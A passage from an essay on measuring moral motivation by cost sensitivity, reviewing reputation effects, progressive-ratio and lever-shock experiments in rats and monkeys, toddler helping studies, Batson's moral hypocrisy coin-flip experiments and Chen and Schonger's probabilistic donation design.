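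In a proper cost test the experimenter announces the cost, which amounts to opening the envelope for player 1. If player 2 then judged her only by whether she defected, a calculating player 1 would refuse a temptation of 9 and accept one of 11, because her break point would be a/(1 − w), or 10. That point depends on what the relationship is worth to her, not on how much good she does for player 2. But a player who had learned to disregard costs might also disregard an announced one, and she would have a further reason to if an audience admired her for it.

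*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a related model, in which people decide whether to contribute to a joint project and observers then decide whom to trust. None of the equilibrium conditions includes the public benefit of contributing. People contribute because it wins them trust, and may do so even when it does no good, as with some displays of loyalty. Varying the moral stakes while keeping the audience and the sacrifice the same should therefore help expose a person who wants only to be trusted.

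### Do people avoid counting the cost to win trust?

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, participants chose whether to find out exactly how much cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers recorded how long participants considered the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when other people could observe how they decided. Those who did so seemed more trustworthy to others than people who had calculated first, and they were in fact more trustworthy.

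These findings suggest that the audience was partly right. Persistence can be good evidence of character even when some people persist only for show, as long as doing so isn't worthwhile for most people who lack that character. *Cooperating to show that you care* states that an honest signal must bring a net benefit to honest signallers but not to dishonest ones.

However, there is reason to doubt the experimental result. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments for *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, testing one central finding from each. They reproduced 14 of the findings but not the one from the study by Jordan and colleagues, even though they had 1,826 participants, compared with 735 in the original analysis. The study's other findings may still hold. The game shows only that a self-interested person can have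 a reason not to count costs, and this is true however many people act on that reason. In Bonn, more donors turned down €100 when a committee was listening, which is better evidence that an audience makes people persist.

### How much persistence proves

A small calculation shows how much an audience can weaken a cost test. Suppose an experimenter tests 200 helpers, 100 with a moral motive and 100 with an instrumental one. In private, at some high cost, 80% of the moral helpers and 20% of the instrumental ones persist. Of the 100 who persist, 80 are moral, so seeing a randomly chosen helper persist raises the probability that she has a moral motive from 50% to 80%.

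Now suppose an audience is present, and 70% of the instrumental helpers persist for the sake of their reputations. The number who persist rises to 150, and 80 of them are moral:

80/(80 + 70) = 53%

The experimenter has learned almost nothing, even though the moral helpers behaved as before. Stopping is also less informative, because 40% of those who stopped in front of the audience had a moral motive (20 of 50), compared with 20% of those who stopped in private (20 of 100).

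The result also depends on how common moral motives are among the helpers. If only 40 of the 200 had one, persistence in private would raise the probability that a helper had a moral motive from 20% to 50%, and persistence before an audience would raise it to 22%.

Repeating the test in front of the same audience would hardly help, because a helper who persists for her reputation will probably do so again. Sending the audience away is much more useful. If 50 of the 70 instrumental helpers then drop out and the moral ones carry on, the figure returns to 80%. The 20 instrumental helpers who remain may want a reward that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

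### Matching each rival with a control

The table gives the simplest prediction for each source of persistence. Its last column covers changes such as a kitchen having nobody left to feed, or a friend releasing someone from a promise. The agent has to know about the change without the audience knowing.

| Source of persistence | Same cost, neutral behaviour | Pay removed | Nobody watching | What made it right is gone |
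|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motive | Stops early | Persists | Persists | Stops |
| Pay | Stops early | Stops | Persists | Persists |
| Reputation | Stops early | Persists | Stops | Persists |
| Habit | Stops early | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Indifference to the cost | Persists | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |
| Fanaticism | Stops early | Persists | Persists | Persists if the creed still demands it |
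| Fear of punishment after death | Stops early | Persists | Persists | Stops |

Privacy works less reliably in practice than the table suggests. According to Skeptic's *The Good Side of Virtue Signaling*, Jillian Jordan and David Rand found that people express more outrage at selfish behaviour when they have no chance to show their virtue by helping, even in anonymous games played only once. Their explanation is that people still behave as if their reputations were at stake when nobody can identify them. Hoffman and colleagues likewise suggest that people may have learned not to consider who is watching, so that others can expect them to cooperate when nobody is watching. A person with this habit would persist in private without caring much about anyone, and an experimenter would have to use the last column of the table to identify her.

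Changing the moral stakes, as in the example of the two volunteers, is a milder version of the change in that column. It is often easier than removing the good altogether, and fairer to people who would feel foolish leaving halfway through a shift.

Mao and colleagues set two criteria for concluding that one individual is acting more morally than another. The individual must be less sensitive to cost in morally relevant behaviour, and must also show "adaptive cost sensitivity" in morally neutral behaviour, which means still cutting back sensibly when something unimportant becomes more costly. Their experiment, on simulated agents, tested only the first criterion.

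Together the criteria rule out general indifference to cost, and also fearlessness if the neutral behaviour is equally dangerous. Every other rival explanation in the table can satisfy both. A habitual volunteer, a reputation-seeker and a fanatic may all persist in one behaviour as its cost rises but give up others. Even pay can produce this pattern if it is given only for the moral behaviour, since neither criterion requires an experimenter to remove it.

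Neither criterion requires the behaviour to respond to the good it does. Hoffman and colleagues come closer to this when they remark that voters want a leader to think hard about how many people a war would kill, but not about how the decision would affect the leader's own chances of re-election. Such a leader would ignore private costs and be very sensitive to moral stakes. A test for both would rule out most other sources of persistence, though a leader who feared hell might still pass.

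## How cost sensitivity is measured, in animals and young children

Many of the methods for measuring cost sensitivity come from research on how badly animals want food.

### Raising the price of a pellet

In a progressive ratio schedule, a rat first learns to get food by pressing a lever. The experimenter then requires more presses for each new reward. In Mao and colleagues' example, the first reward takes 2 presses, and the next four take 4, 8, 16 and 32. The point at which the rat eventually stops pressing is called its break point.

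Researchers record break points in different ways. Suppose a rat earns the reward that takes 16 presses but gives up before it reaches 32. *Early Alterations in Operant Performance and Prominent Huntingtin Aggregation*, a study of a rat model of Huntington's disease, uses the highest requirement the animal completed, here 16. *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* uses the number of rewards earned, here 4. *Selective memory and behavioral alterations after ambient ultrafine particulate matter exposure* uses the requirement in force when the session ended, here 32. The choice affects how big a difference looks. If the rat completed one more step, its break point would be 25% higher measured in rewards and 100% higher measured in presses.

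Like the driver who refuses her eleventh lift, the rat may also stop for reasons other than the higher requirement. By the time it has to press 16 times, it has already pressed 14 times and eaten three pellets, so it may be tired or full. Raising the requirement from one day to the next avoids most of this problem, but takes much longer.

Another method gives the animal a choice. A rat learns that one arm of a T-shaped maze holds a large reward and the other a small one. The experimenter then blocks the large-reward arm with a barrier that the rat can climb with some effort, and records how often it does so. This gives a rate at one level of difficulty rather than a break point.

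Effort discounting combines the two methods. It starts like the maze test, but each time the rat chooses the large reward, the experimenter makes that reward smaller or the barrier harder to climb for the next trial, until the rat takes the small reward. Suppose a rat climbs for four pellets rather than take two without climbing, but takes the two when only three are behind the barrier. Its indifference point is between three and four pellets, so avoiding the climb is worth one to two pellets to the rat.

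An indifference point puts effort and food on the same scale, unlike the other two methods. An experimenter can measure a rat's concern for another animal the same way, by replacing the extra pellets with a benefit to that animal and seeing how much food the rat will give up for it.

### Break point, slope and elasticity

Break point, slope and price elasticity all describe how an agent responds to cost, and people often confuse them. The break point marks where the agent stops, while the slope is the change in how often it acts, in percentage points, for each extra unit of cost. Elasticity compares percentage changes. When the change in cost is large, the percentages depend on whether one starts from the old cost or the new one. Researchers avoid this by calculating an arc elasticity between the two points. One version uses logarithms:

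elasticity = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₂/P₁)

where P is the cost and Q is how often the behaviour occurs.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have many chances to help someone, who comes to harm whenever they don't. Helping takes 2 minutes at first and 8 minutes later.

| Behaviour | At 2 minutes | At 8 minutes | Slope per minute | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann helps | 99% | 96% | −0.5 points | −0.02 |
| Ann allows harm | 1% | 4% | +0.5 points | 1.00 |
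| Ben helps | 60% | 57% | −0.5 points | −0.04 |
| Ben allows harm | 40% | 43% | +0.5 points | 0.05 |

Ann's helping has an elasticity of about −0.02, so she seems almost indifferent to the cost. But the harm she allows has an elasticity of 1, so it quadruples when the cost does. Both figures are correct, because the same change of three percentage points is tiny compared with the 99% rate at which she helps and large compared with the 1% rate at which she allows harm.

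The comparison with Ben is more worrying. His slope is the same as Ann's, and he lets far more people come to harm at both costs, but the elasticity of the harm he allows is about a twentieth of hers. A researcher who looked only at that elasticity would conclude that he is much less sensitive to cost. An elasticity is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports which behaviour it describes and how common that behaviour was to begin with. Neither Ann nor Ben has reached a break point, since both still help most of the time.

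Someone who never helps has a slope of zero because the behaviour can't become any rarer. This floor effect looks like perfect indifference to cost. *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, 2020) describes a floor effect in an experiment where pressing one lever shocked another rat. Some rats had nearly stopped pressing that lever by the end of the first day, so their behaviour could hardly change on later days.

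An agent can't help more than 100% of the time, so a high rate of helping can hide an effect. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats did not release a companion more readily if they had been trapped themselves, probably because they already released it on most trials. Similarly, if cost has no effect when helping is near this ceiling, the costs tested may have been too low.

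Group averages can also mislead. If ten rats each stop abruptly at a different cost, the group average falls gradually as the cost rises, even though no rat changed its behavior gradually.

### Refusing food that hurts another animal

In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (1964), Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris trained 15 monkeys to pull two chains for food, one of which delivered twice as much as the other. They then made the chain that gave more food also shock another monkey in plain view. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the other chain. Of the remaining five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. *Understanding social attachment* describes a similar report by Russell Church that rats stopped pressing a lever for food when it also shocked a neighbouring rat.

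The ten monkeys faced only one cost, half of their food. For the two that fasted, the cost rose by itself as they got hungrier each day, and twelve days is a strikingly long fast. But the experiment doesn't show what the monkeys wanted, because a shocked monkey screams and thrashes, and they may have been avoiding the commotion.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues used better controls. Each rat chose between two levers that both delivered one sucrose pellet, but one was twice as hard to press. Once a rat showed a preference for one lever, pressing that lever also shocked a rat in the next compartment. Over three days, 9 of 24 rats switched significantly to the other lever, reducing their use of the harmful one by 25% to 80%. Six rats sometimes refused to press either lever, and one of them skipped 32 of its 60 free choices.

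When the researchers insulated the neighbours from the shocks, only 1 of 14 rats switched. In another group of eight rats, the neighbours received as many shocks as the neighbours of the rats that had switched most, but at times unrelated to the lever. None of the eight switched. So a neighbour's distress made rats change levers only when it followed from what they did.

The researchers then tested two new groups, using levers that were equally easy to press. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, three of seven rats switched to the harmless lever. When the harmful lever gave three pellets, none of 11 switched. The neighbour's shock was the same in both groups, so the only difference was whether a rat gave up one pellet or two by switching.

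Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues did not measure how much food any individual rat would give up to spare another rat a shock, because no rat was tested with both a one-pellet and a two-pellet loss. The groups were also small, so the results are only weak evidence that rats will give up one pellet but not two. Rats can also fail to switch levers when they would lose little food by switching. The researchers found no significant switching in 21 rats that had practised until they chose one lever more than 80% of the time, possibly because these rats were acting out of habit.

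Another comparison serves partly as a neutral control. After the shocks ended, the researchers offered three pellets for the lever each rat had been using less. Rats that had ignored their neighbour's pain changed levers for food about as much as the others did, so they could change their behaviour. A stricter control would measure how many pellets a rat gives up to avoid something unpleasant that hurts nobody, such as a loud buzzer.

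*Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later version of the task by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever delivered no food, so a rat had to give up its whole reward to spare its neighbour. Females tended to give more shocks than males in this version, whereas Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes. The task is still fairly new, and Charron and colleagues think it needs more replication.

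Researchers can also judge how strong a rat's concern for another rat is by comparing it with the rat's response to the threat of a shock to itself. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, sounds signaled whether pressing a lever might shock the rat itself, another rat or neither. The rats pressed less often when the other rat was in danger than when neither was, and significantly less often still when they were in danger themselves.

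### Opening the door for a cagemate

In the best-known experiment on helping in rats, which used no shocks, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011, *Helping a cagemate in need*) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate locked in a plastic tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping the door over, which took about a week of daily sessions to learn. Eventually, 23 of 30 rats regularly opened the door within minutes, compared with 5 of 40 in the control groups, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty while the cagemate sat behind a screen.

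In another test, each of nine rats faced two tubes, one holding its cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. The rats opened both equally quickly, and in about half the trials the freed cagemate got some of the chocolate. On average the free rats ate 3.5 of the five chips, while rats with no cagemate to free ate 4.8. The rats didn't have to choose between cagemate and chocolate, so their equal speed doesn't show that they value the two equally. A rat could open the chocolate first, eat all of it, and then free its cagemate. At most, helping meant a short delay and, for rats that let their cagemate share, the loss of a chip or two.

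The researchers also found that the rats that learned to open the door were bolder than the others, as measured by how quickly they approached the edge of an open cage in a separate test. So a rat that failed to help may have been more frightened rather than less concerned, and a rat that helped may, like the fearless soldier, have had little fear to overcome.

Much of the later debate is about whether the free rat just wanted company. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used a devaluation test to check this, arranging for the trapped rat to escape into a separate arena where the two could not meet. Nine rats passed the test, because they kept opening the door for a trapped rat but eventually stopped opening an empty tube. However, they had already spent twelve days learning to open the door when doing so led to contact. Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) recount in *No evidence tube entrapment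 distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* that two other teams began with untrained rats, which did not keep opening the door when the trapped rat escaped to a more distant chamber.

Nugroho and colleagues also doubt that the trapped rat needs help. Rats and hamsters live in burrows, and a plastic tube may feel like one. Hachiga and colleagues had earlier found that rats locked in a tube for ten minutes afterwards pressed a lever to get back in. Nugroho and colleagues locked rats in a tube during four sessions, then left it open in a fifth. The rats spent more time in and near it than expected by chance. These results are a serious problem for the original experiment, though a rat that likes sitting in an open tube might still dislike being locked in one.

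The best evidence against the company explanation comes from an experiment described in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, in which one rat was in a pool and another could open a door to let it into a dry area. Rats opened the door when the pool held water but not when it was empty. The reward, a companion, was the same in both cases and only the stakes for the other rat changed, so the difference must have come from that rat's need.

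### Making rats work for the door

None of these door-opening experiments raised the cost, but Kalamari, Kentrop and colleagues (2021) did in *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation*. They replaced the tube's door with an automatic one that opened when the free rat pressed a lever. The required number of presses rose between sessions, from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20, 25 and beyond. A rat had ten minutes to meet each requirement and had to meet it twice before moving on.

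In one experiment, ten normally reared rats pressed up to about 15 times on average to free a trapped partner into their own compartment. They pressed up to about 25 times to reach a partner that was moving freely in the next compartment. Rats working to end a partner's distress would be expected to press more for the trapped one. Further pairs, five in each housing group, gave a similar result when the trapped partner escaped into a separate compartment.

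The result is uncertain because the researchers always tested the rats with a trapped partner first, so practice may have helped the rats in the later tests with a free partner. They chose this order because pilot studies had suggested that order mattered. In a larger experiment, the difference between trapped and free partners was not significant. Still, neither experiment gave any sign that rats work harder for a trapped partner.

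The same rats also worked for sugar, which served as a close to neutral control. Among normally housed rats, those with higher break points for sugar also had higher break points for freeing a partner (a correlation of 0.73). Much of what the test measured was therefore a general willingness to press levers.

Other rats had grown up in large, complicated cages with nine companions. These rats worked as hard for sugar as the normally housed ones, so they weren't more averse to effort in general. But they worked less hard to open the door, whether or not the partner was trapped. They may have needed company less, which would again suggest that contact was a large part of the reward.

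Rats in the first experiment pressed up to about 95 times for a sugar pellet, compared with 15 times for a partner. These numbers can't be used to compare how much the rats valued each, because the researchers restricted the rats' food before the sugar test and increased the required number of presses within one session instead of over many days. To compare the two motives, an experimenter would have to use the same schedule and keep the rats equally hungry in both tests, or let them choose between the sugar and the partner.

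| Experiment | Private cost | Reward to the helper | The other animal's need | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masserman and colleagues | Half the food | Not varied | Shock or no shock | None |
| Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues | Not varied | Contact allowed or prevented | Trapped or not | Opening a tube for chocolate |
| Kalamari and colleagues | Rising number of presses | Contact allowed or prevented | Trapped or not | Pressing for sugar |
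| Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues | One pellet or two, in different groups | Not varied | Shock or no shock | Changing levers for food |

The experiment by Kalamari and colleagues comes closest to a complete cost test, and it gives the least support to the idea that rats want to rescue each other.

### Relief, empathy and moral concern

A rat that frees its cagemate because the cagemate is distressed, and not for company, might still want only its own relief. Animals often catch distress from one another, which researchers call emotional contagion. A rat upset by its neighbour's cries has a reason to stop them, just as it has a reason to switch off a loud noise. That motive is instrumental, unlike empathic concern, which is directed at the other animal's welfare.

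Even a very high break point for helping doesn't show whether a rat is concerned for another animal or wants to stop feeling bad itself, because animals also work hard to escape unpleasant things. *Effects of optimism on motivation in rats* tested each rat on separate progressive ratio schedules, one for earning a sugar solution and another for avoiding punishment.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think empathy is the likely motive, but their simplest explanation is that rats open the door to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". In Neuroscience News' *Rats avoid to hurt other rats*, Christian Keysers, one of the researchers on the shock experiment, says the team didn't know whether its rats were selfish or altruistic, and that we don't always know this about people either.

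Several findings suggest that the helper's own feelings matter a great deal. Rats given the anti-anxiety drug opened a tube for chocolate but not for a cagemate. They could still open the door, so the drug had probably removed whatever made a trapped cagemate upsetting. In the shock experiment, the rats that switched levers had received a few shocks themselves beforehand. Of 14 rats without that experience, only two switched. When Kalamari and colleagues first tried a much smaller tube, in which the trapped rats struggled and soiled themselves, the free rats kept away from the tube and did not press the lever.

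These findings fit a desire for relief, but they don't rule out concern. People who can't feel distress at another's pain may also find it harder to care about it, and someone who cares deeply may be too horrified to act. An experimenter could separate the two motives by giving the rat an easy escape, such as a quiet compartment where it can't hear or smell its cagemate. A rat that wants relief should leave whenever leaving takes less effort than opening the door. If it stays and opens the door instead, relief is a poor explanation.

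Even a rat that passed this test would show only a very limited kind of moral motive. If it wanted its cagemate's suffering to end, and not as a means to something else, it would care *de re* about one of the things that make helping right. It would not need any idea of rightness, so some philosophers would deny that it acts morally. Its concern might also be limited to rats it knows. Kalamari and colleagues mention a follow-up to the tube experiment in which rats freed familiar rats but not unfamiliar ones, although a stranger's suffering is just as good a reason to help. In the shock experiment, however, rats also reduced their use of a lever that hurt strangers.

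### Toddlers, obstacles and heavy blocks

Toddlers are easier to study in one respect, because an adult can show them clearly what she needs. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Felix Warneken and colleagues had an adult reach in vain for an object that a child could hand over. In the first experiment, 36 children aged 18 months helped more often when the adult was reaching for the object than when she was not, and offering them a reward made no difference. In a second experiment, children still helped when they had to get past obstacles to reach the object. Chimpanzees behaved in much the same way.

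The first experiment is good evidence that the children were responding to what the adult wanted and not working for the reward on offer. The second is weaker evidence about cost, because toddlers like climbing over things and may have enjoyed the obstacles. Mao and colleagues describe a related task with a more obvious cost, in which children had to put down an enjoyable toy to fetch an object for an adult. *Direct cost does not impact on young children's spontaneous helping behavior* also addresses whether young children help at an immediate cost to themselves. Earlier work had not firmly established this, according to the paper's introduction, and its title reports that direct cost had no effect on spontaneous helping.

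In *Infants' prosocial behavior is governed by cost-benefit analyses* (2018), Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave 160 children aged 18 months the chance to help an adult by carrying a block across a room. The children helped less often when the block was heavy than when it was light. When the researchers made the task itself more rewarding, more children carried the heavy block.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Getting past a few obstacles may take little effort and carrying a heavy block a lot, in which case both teams may have measured parts of the same curve relating effort to helping. Sommerville and colleagues also found that children with more walking experience were more likely to carry the heavy block. Carrying it was presumably harder for a child who had only just learned to walk, so a ranking of these toddlers by willingness to help would partly reflect how well they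 walked.

Some children also fail to help because they can't work out what to do. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, argue that a child has to understand both what somebody wants and how to bring it about. A toddler who watches an adult struggle with an unfamiliar machine may care a lot and still do nothing. Making a task harder to do may also make it harder to understand, so the children should practise it before the test.

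Rewards are difficult to remove too, because some of them come from helping itself. In *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, children looked happier when they gave away their own treats than when giving cost them nothing. If children help to feel good, this reward may grow with the cost, as B's reputation did on the three-hour bus ride. But the pleasure need not be their motive, since a child who wants a puppet to have a treat will be pleased when the puppet gets it.

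In other studies of toddlers, helping has no cost, so the results give little evidence of whether children would persist if it did. *Why help others?* describes an experiment in which children aged two and a half could pull one lever to get a reward for themselves, or another to get a reward for themselves and another child. Most made the generous choice to reward both, but they gave up nothing by doing so.

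Researchers should be able to vary the stakes with children this young. In *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, 16-month-olds preferred a character who had helped somebody up a steep hill to one who had helped somebody up a gentle slope. They showed no clear preference when the characters had done something harder or easier themselves, without helping anyone. So they noticed how much the help was needed, at least when judging others.

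An experimenter could extend the test with the blocks by having each child carry light and heavy blocks to an adult who badly needs them, to an adult who could easily manage without them, and into a box as part of a game. If children almost stopped playing the game when the blocks were heavy but helped only slightly less, and were most willing to carry heavy blocks to the adult who badly needed them, it would be hard to believe that they were helping for fun. They might still be hoping for praise, so the experimenter would also have to vary whether the adult could see who had brought the blocks.

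## Experiments on honesty and fairness in adults

Adults can understand a moral rule, weigh it against money and say afterwards how well they think they behaved. They also care about what they think of themselves, even when no experimenter is watching. Much of the research on adults tries to separate the wish to do right from the wish to seem right, whether to others or to themselves.

### A coin behind a closed door

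Batson (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, reports three small experiments with 80 female undergraduates. Each woman had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes the set-up. One task was easy and earned a ticket in a raffle for $30, while the other was tedious and earned nothing. Each woman decided alone behind a closed door. She would never meet the other participant, who would not learn that anyone had made a choice.

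In the first experiment, the researchers did not mention morality. Sixteen of 20 women took the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was the moral thing to do. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant "morally right", those who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, compared with 8.4 among those who gave it away.

In the second experiment, the researchers told 20 other women that earlier participants thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance of the better task, and offered them a coin to flip. Ten women flipped it, and nine of them took the better task, as did nine of the ten who didn't flip. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten women only about 1% of the time, so some of those who flipped almost certainly ignored the result. Even so, those who took the better task after a flip rated their choice 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 among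 those who had not flipped.

The remaining 40 women could accept an assignment that the experimenter had already made. They were significantly more likely to accept it when it gave them the better task.

With an unmarked coin, a person can decide after the flip which side meant what. Batson's group therefore labelled the sides, but *Moral Hypocrisy*, their 1999 paper, reports that the results were still not fair. Batson also wanted to check whether honest winners explained why people who flipped thought better of themselves. In a later version, the researchers separated honest winners from cheats by secretly watching the flips through a tiny opening in the paper that covered a window. According to Sie, the cheats rated their choice 5.56, still higher than the 3.89 of people who took the better task without flipping, so the honest winners did not explain the difference.

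When the researchers hung a mirror in the room, people who flipped the coin divided the tasks fairly, and among those who didn't flip, the share taking the better task fell to 62%. The mirror didn't change what people gave up by being fair or how much the other participant benefited. Its effect suggests that people had been able to cheat because they avoided comparing what they did with the rule they had just read.

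The mirror had this effect only when the researchers had stated the rule beforehand. When they had not, participants in front of the mirror adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour. In one such group of about 14 people, four said taking the better task was the most moral choice, and five said there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. In groups this small, two or three people could change the percentages a lot.

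Another team, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz, later found much the same behaviour in three studies with 256 participants in all (*Moral hypocrisy*, 2014). People would let an apparently fair coin decide how much money they got only if they could fudge the result.

### Integrity, hypocrisy and electric shocks

In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally*, Batson and Thompson name three possible motives. Moral integrity is the desire to be moral. Moral hypocrisy is the desire to appear moral while, if possible, avoiding the cost of being moral. Overpowered integrity describes a person who sets out to be moral but gives up once the cost becomes clear.

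Offering to let the experimenter flip the coin might distinguish a hypocrite from a person of overpowered integrity, even though both may end up with the better task. A hypocrite should refuse, because she can ignore her own flip but not someone else's. Sie describes an unpublished experiment in which Batson's group made this offer. Of the participants who decided to use a coin, 80% let the experimenter flip it, which suggests that most of them meant to be fair.

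To make fairness riskier for participants, the researchers then announced that anyone who did badly at the worse task would get mild but uncomfortable electric shocks. Only 25% now let the experimenter flip the coin, and half of the participants took the better task. The 25% may be a share of all participants, not only of those who used a coin. If so, about half of the coin users still chose the experimenter's flip, and the fall from 80% is smaller than it looks. In another version with shocks, only 30% of people used the coin, and everyone took the better task.

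Batson and Thompson comment that setting morality aside whenever it requires personal sacrifice is "tantamount to having no real principles at all". But the shocks raised the moral stakes as well as the personal sacrifice, because a participant who avoided the worse task left another person to face the shocks.

The model of the two volunteers shows why this matters. Suppose that a participant chooses the fair procedure if its private cost c is no greater than w·s + r, where r is now the satisfaction of having behaved well. If the shocks make the worse task k times as bad for whoever does it, both c and s are multiplied by k. She then chooses fairly if

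kc ≤ k·w·s + r

which is the same as

c ≤ w·s + r/k

In this model, the shocks don't change the part of a participant's motivation that comes from concern for the other person. They only make r relatively less important. So a participant who gives up fairness because of the shocks must have been relying partly on the satisfaction of behaving well. But the model may be wrong about her, because her concern for a stranger may not double when the danger to the stranger doubles. In that case, she could have cared about fairness but had that concern outweighed by the shocks.

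In a cleaner version, the experimenter would tell the participant that only she risks shocks and that the other participant would do the same dull task without them. Her own risk would then rise while the stakes for the other participant stayed the same.

### Whether anyone had to flip the coin

Sie doubts that the participants who took the better task did anything wrong. Suppose two people kneel at the same moment to help someone pick up spilled groceries, and both see an expensive bracelet on the ground. It would be awkward for one of them to grab it, because the other has an equal claim. But if the second helper arrives a moment later, the first has been lucky and has no obligation to share. Sie thinks Batson's participants could see themselves as the lucky first arrival, because the other participant was out of sight and the experimenter had given them the right to choose.

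On this view, a rating of 4.4 need not be an admission of wrongdoing. People asked what would be most moral may describe what an admirable person would do in an ideal world, and give themselves a middling score for doing something permissible. Similarly, someone might give a low moral rating to buying a silk blouse she doesn't need instead of donating to charity, without thinking she had broken any rule.

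The objection is persuasive for participants who openly took the better task, but less so for those who flipped the coin and ignored the result, since someone who believes she is entitled to the better task has no need to flip. Sie attributes their behavior to the strong effect of calling a rule "moral", which leads some people to deceive themselves into feeling that they have followed it, even if they wouldn't accept the rule on reflection. If so, those participants wanted to feel moral more than they wanted to follow the rule.

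Batson's definition of a moral motive raises a further difficulty. In *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002) distinguish four motives by their ultimate goals. Egoism aims at one's own welfare, altruism at that of one or more other individuals, collectivism at that of a group, and "principlism" at upholding a moral principle. As a review of Batson's book *What's Wrong with Morality?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, he counts only principlism as moral. In his terms, someone who helps a frail man with his groceries because she cares about him has an altruistic motive and so has not shown moral integrity, while someone who helps him out of allegiance to a principle such as "do exactly seven good things on Tuesdays" has shown it.

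The woman who cares about the frail man plainly has a moral motive by the definition used here. The conclusion in *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) that there is "little evidence of moral integrity" therefore doesn't mean that there is little evidence of moral motives. The review reports that the proportion of participants who showed integrity ranged from 10% to 32% across the studies, but these figures are for fairness towards an anonymous stranger who gives people very little reason to feel anything. According to Sie, participants who first imagined how the other person would feel were more influenced by the equal-chance rule, which suggests that concern for others can produce some of the fairness that principle failed to produce.

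The reviewer also suspects that students treat dividing raffle tickets as a game in which people expect each other to try to win. Someone who cheats over a raffle ticket might still divide an inheritance fairly with her sister.

### Choices that may never take effect

Raising the cost of a right action shows how much people will give up to do it, but not whether they care about the action itself or its results. A donor who feels a duty to give and a donor who wants sick people to get medicine may both keep giving as it becomes more expensive. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, try to detect concern for the action itself by varying the probability that a choice takes effect.

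They call a motive consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, so the label covers selfish people as well as altruists. A deontological motive depends on the decision itself. Suppose that a woman has 20 francs and writes down an amount d to give to charity. With probability π, the experimenter carries out her decision. Otherwise a fixed amount κ goes to the charity, whatever she wrote, and she keeps the rest. If she cares only about who ends up with how much, the expected value of writing d is

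V(d) = π·u(20 − d, d) + (1 − π)·u(20 − κ, κ)

where u is how much she values each division of the money. The second part doesn't contain d, so nothing she writes can affect it. The first part is multiplied by π, but this makes every possible gift less important in the same proportion and leaves their ranking unchanged. If 5 francs is her best choice when her decision is certain to count, it is still her best choice when it has a 1% chance of counting.

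The result holds for anyone who prefers a 10% chance of outcome A to a 10% chance of outcome B whenever they prefer A to B and the other 90% is the same. It does not require her to calculate expected values.

A pure deontologist doesn't change her choice either. She first rules out every gift that falls short of her duty and considers consequences only when choosing among the rest. The probability doesn't affect her duty, and for the reason just given it doesn't change how she ranks the permissible gifts.

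But someone who wants both to do her duty and to keep her money will respond to the probability. Suppose that she feels a duty to give 10 francs, and that writing a smaller amount troubles her by (10 − d)²/16, whether or not anyone carries out the decision. The gift costs her π·d francs on average. She therefore chooses d to minimise

π·d + (10 − d)²/16

The minimum is at d = 10 − 8π, so she gives 2.50 francs if her decision has a 15 in 16 chance of counting and 8.50 francs if the chance is 3 in 16. The lower chance reduces the expected cost of giving, but writing down a stingy amount troubles her just as much.

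Chen and Schonger tested this in Zurich, where participants aged 18 to 30 decided how much of 20 francs (10 in one classroom session) to give to Doctors Without Borders. Each wrote an amount on paper and sealed it in an envelope. The researchers then spun a wheel and opened each envelope with probability 3/16 or 15/16. They shredded the unopened envelopes, so nobody else could know what those participants had written. In the 71 envelopes they opened, out of 264, the high-probability group had given 25% on average and the low-probability group 38%.

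One alternative explanation is that people were aiming for a certain expected donation. If nothing goes to charity when the decision doesn't count, a person with that aim should write a larger amount as the probability that it counts falls. If everything goes to charity when the decision doesn't count, she should write a smaller amount. The researchers tested both conditions, and donations were higher at the low probability in each (40% compared with 28% in the first, and 34% compared with 20% in the second).

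The evidence from the envelopes is fairly weak, since the effect was significant only at the 10% level in the main regression. An online experiment gave clearer results. In it, 902 people divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and the Red Cross, and their decisions had between a 1% and a 100% chance of taking effect. Average donations rose from 18% of the bonus when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance, but the experimenters could see every choice. Participants spent about as long on the task at low probabilities as at most higher ones, which is some evidence that they had not stopped thinking and given a conventional answer.

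Adding the probability to the volunteer model shows what this method can detect and an ordinary cost test cannot. Let a be whatever a volunteer gets from the choice itself, even if it never takes effect. She agrees to help if π(w·s − c) + a is at least zero, so her break point is

c* = w·s + a/π

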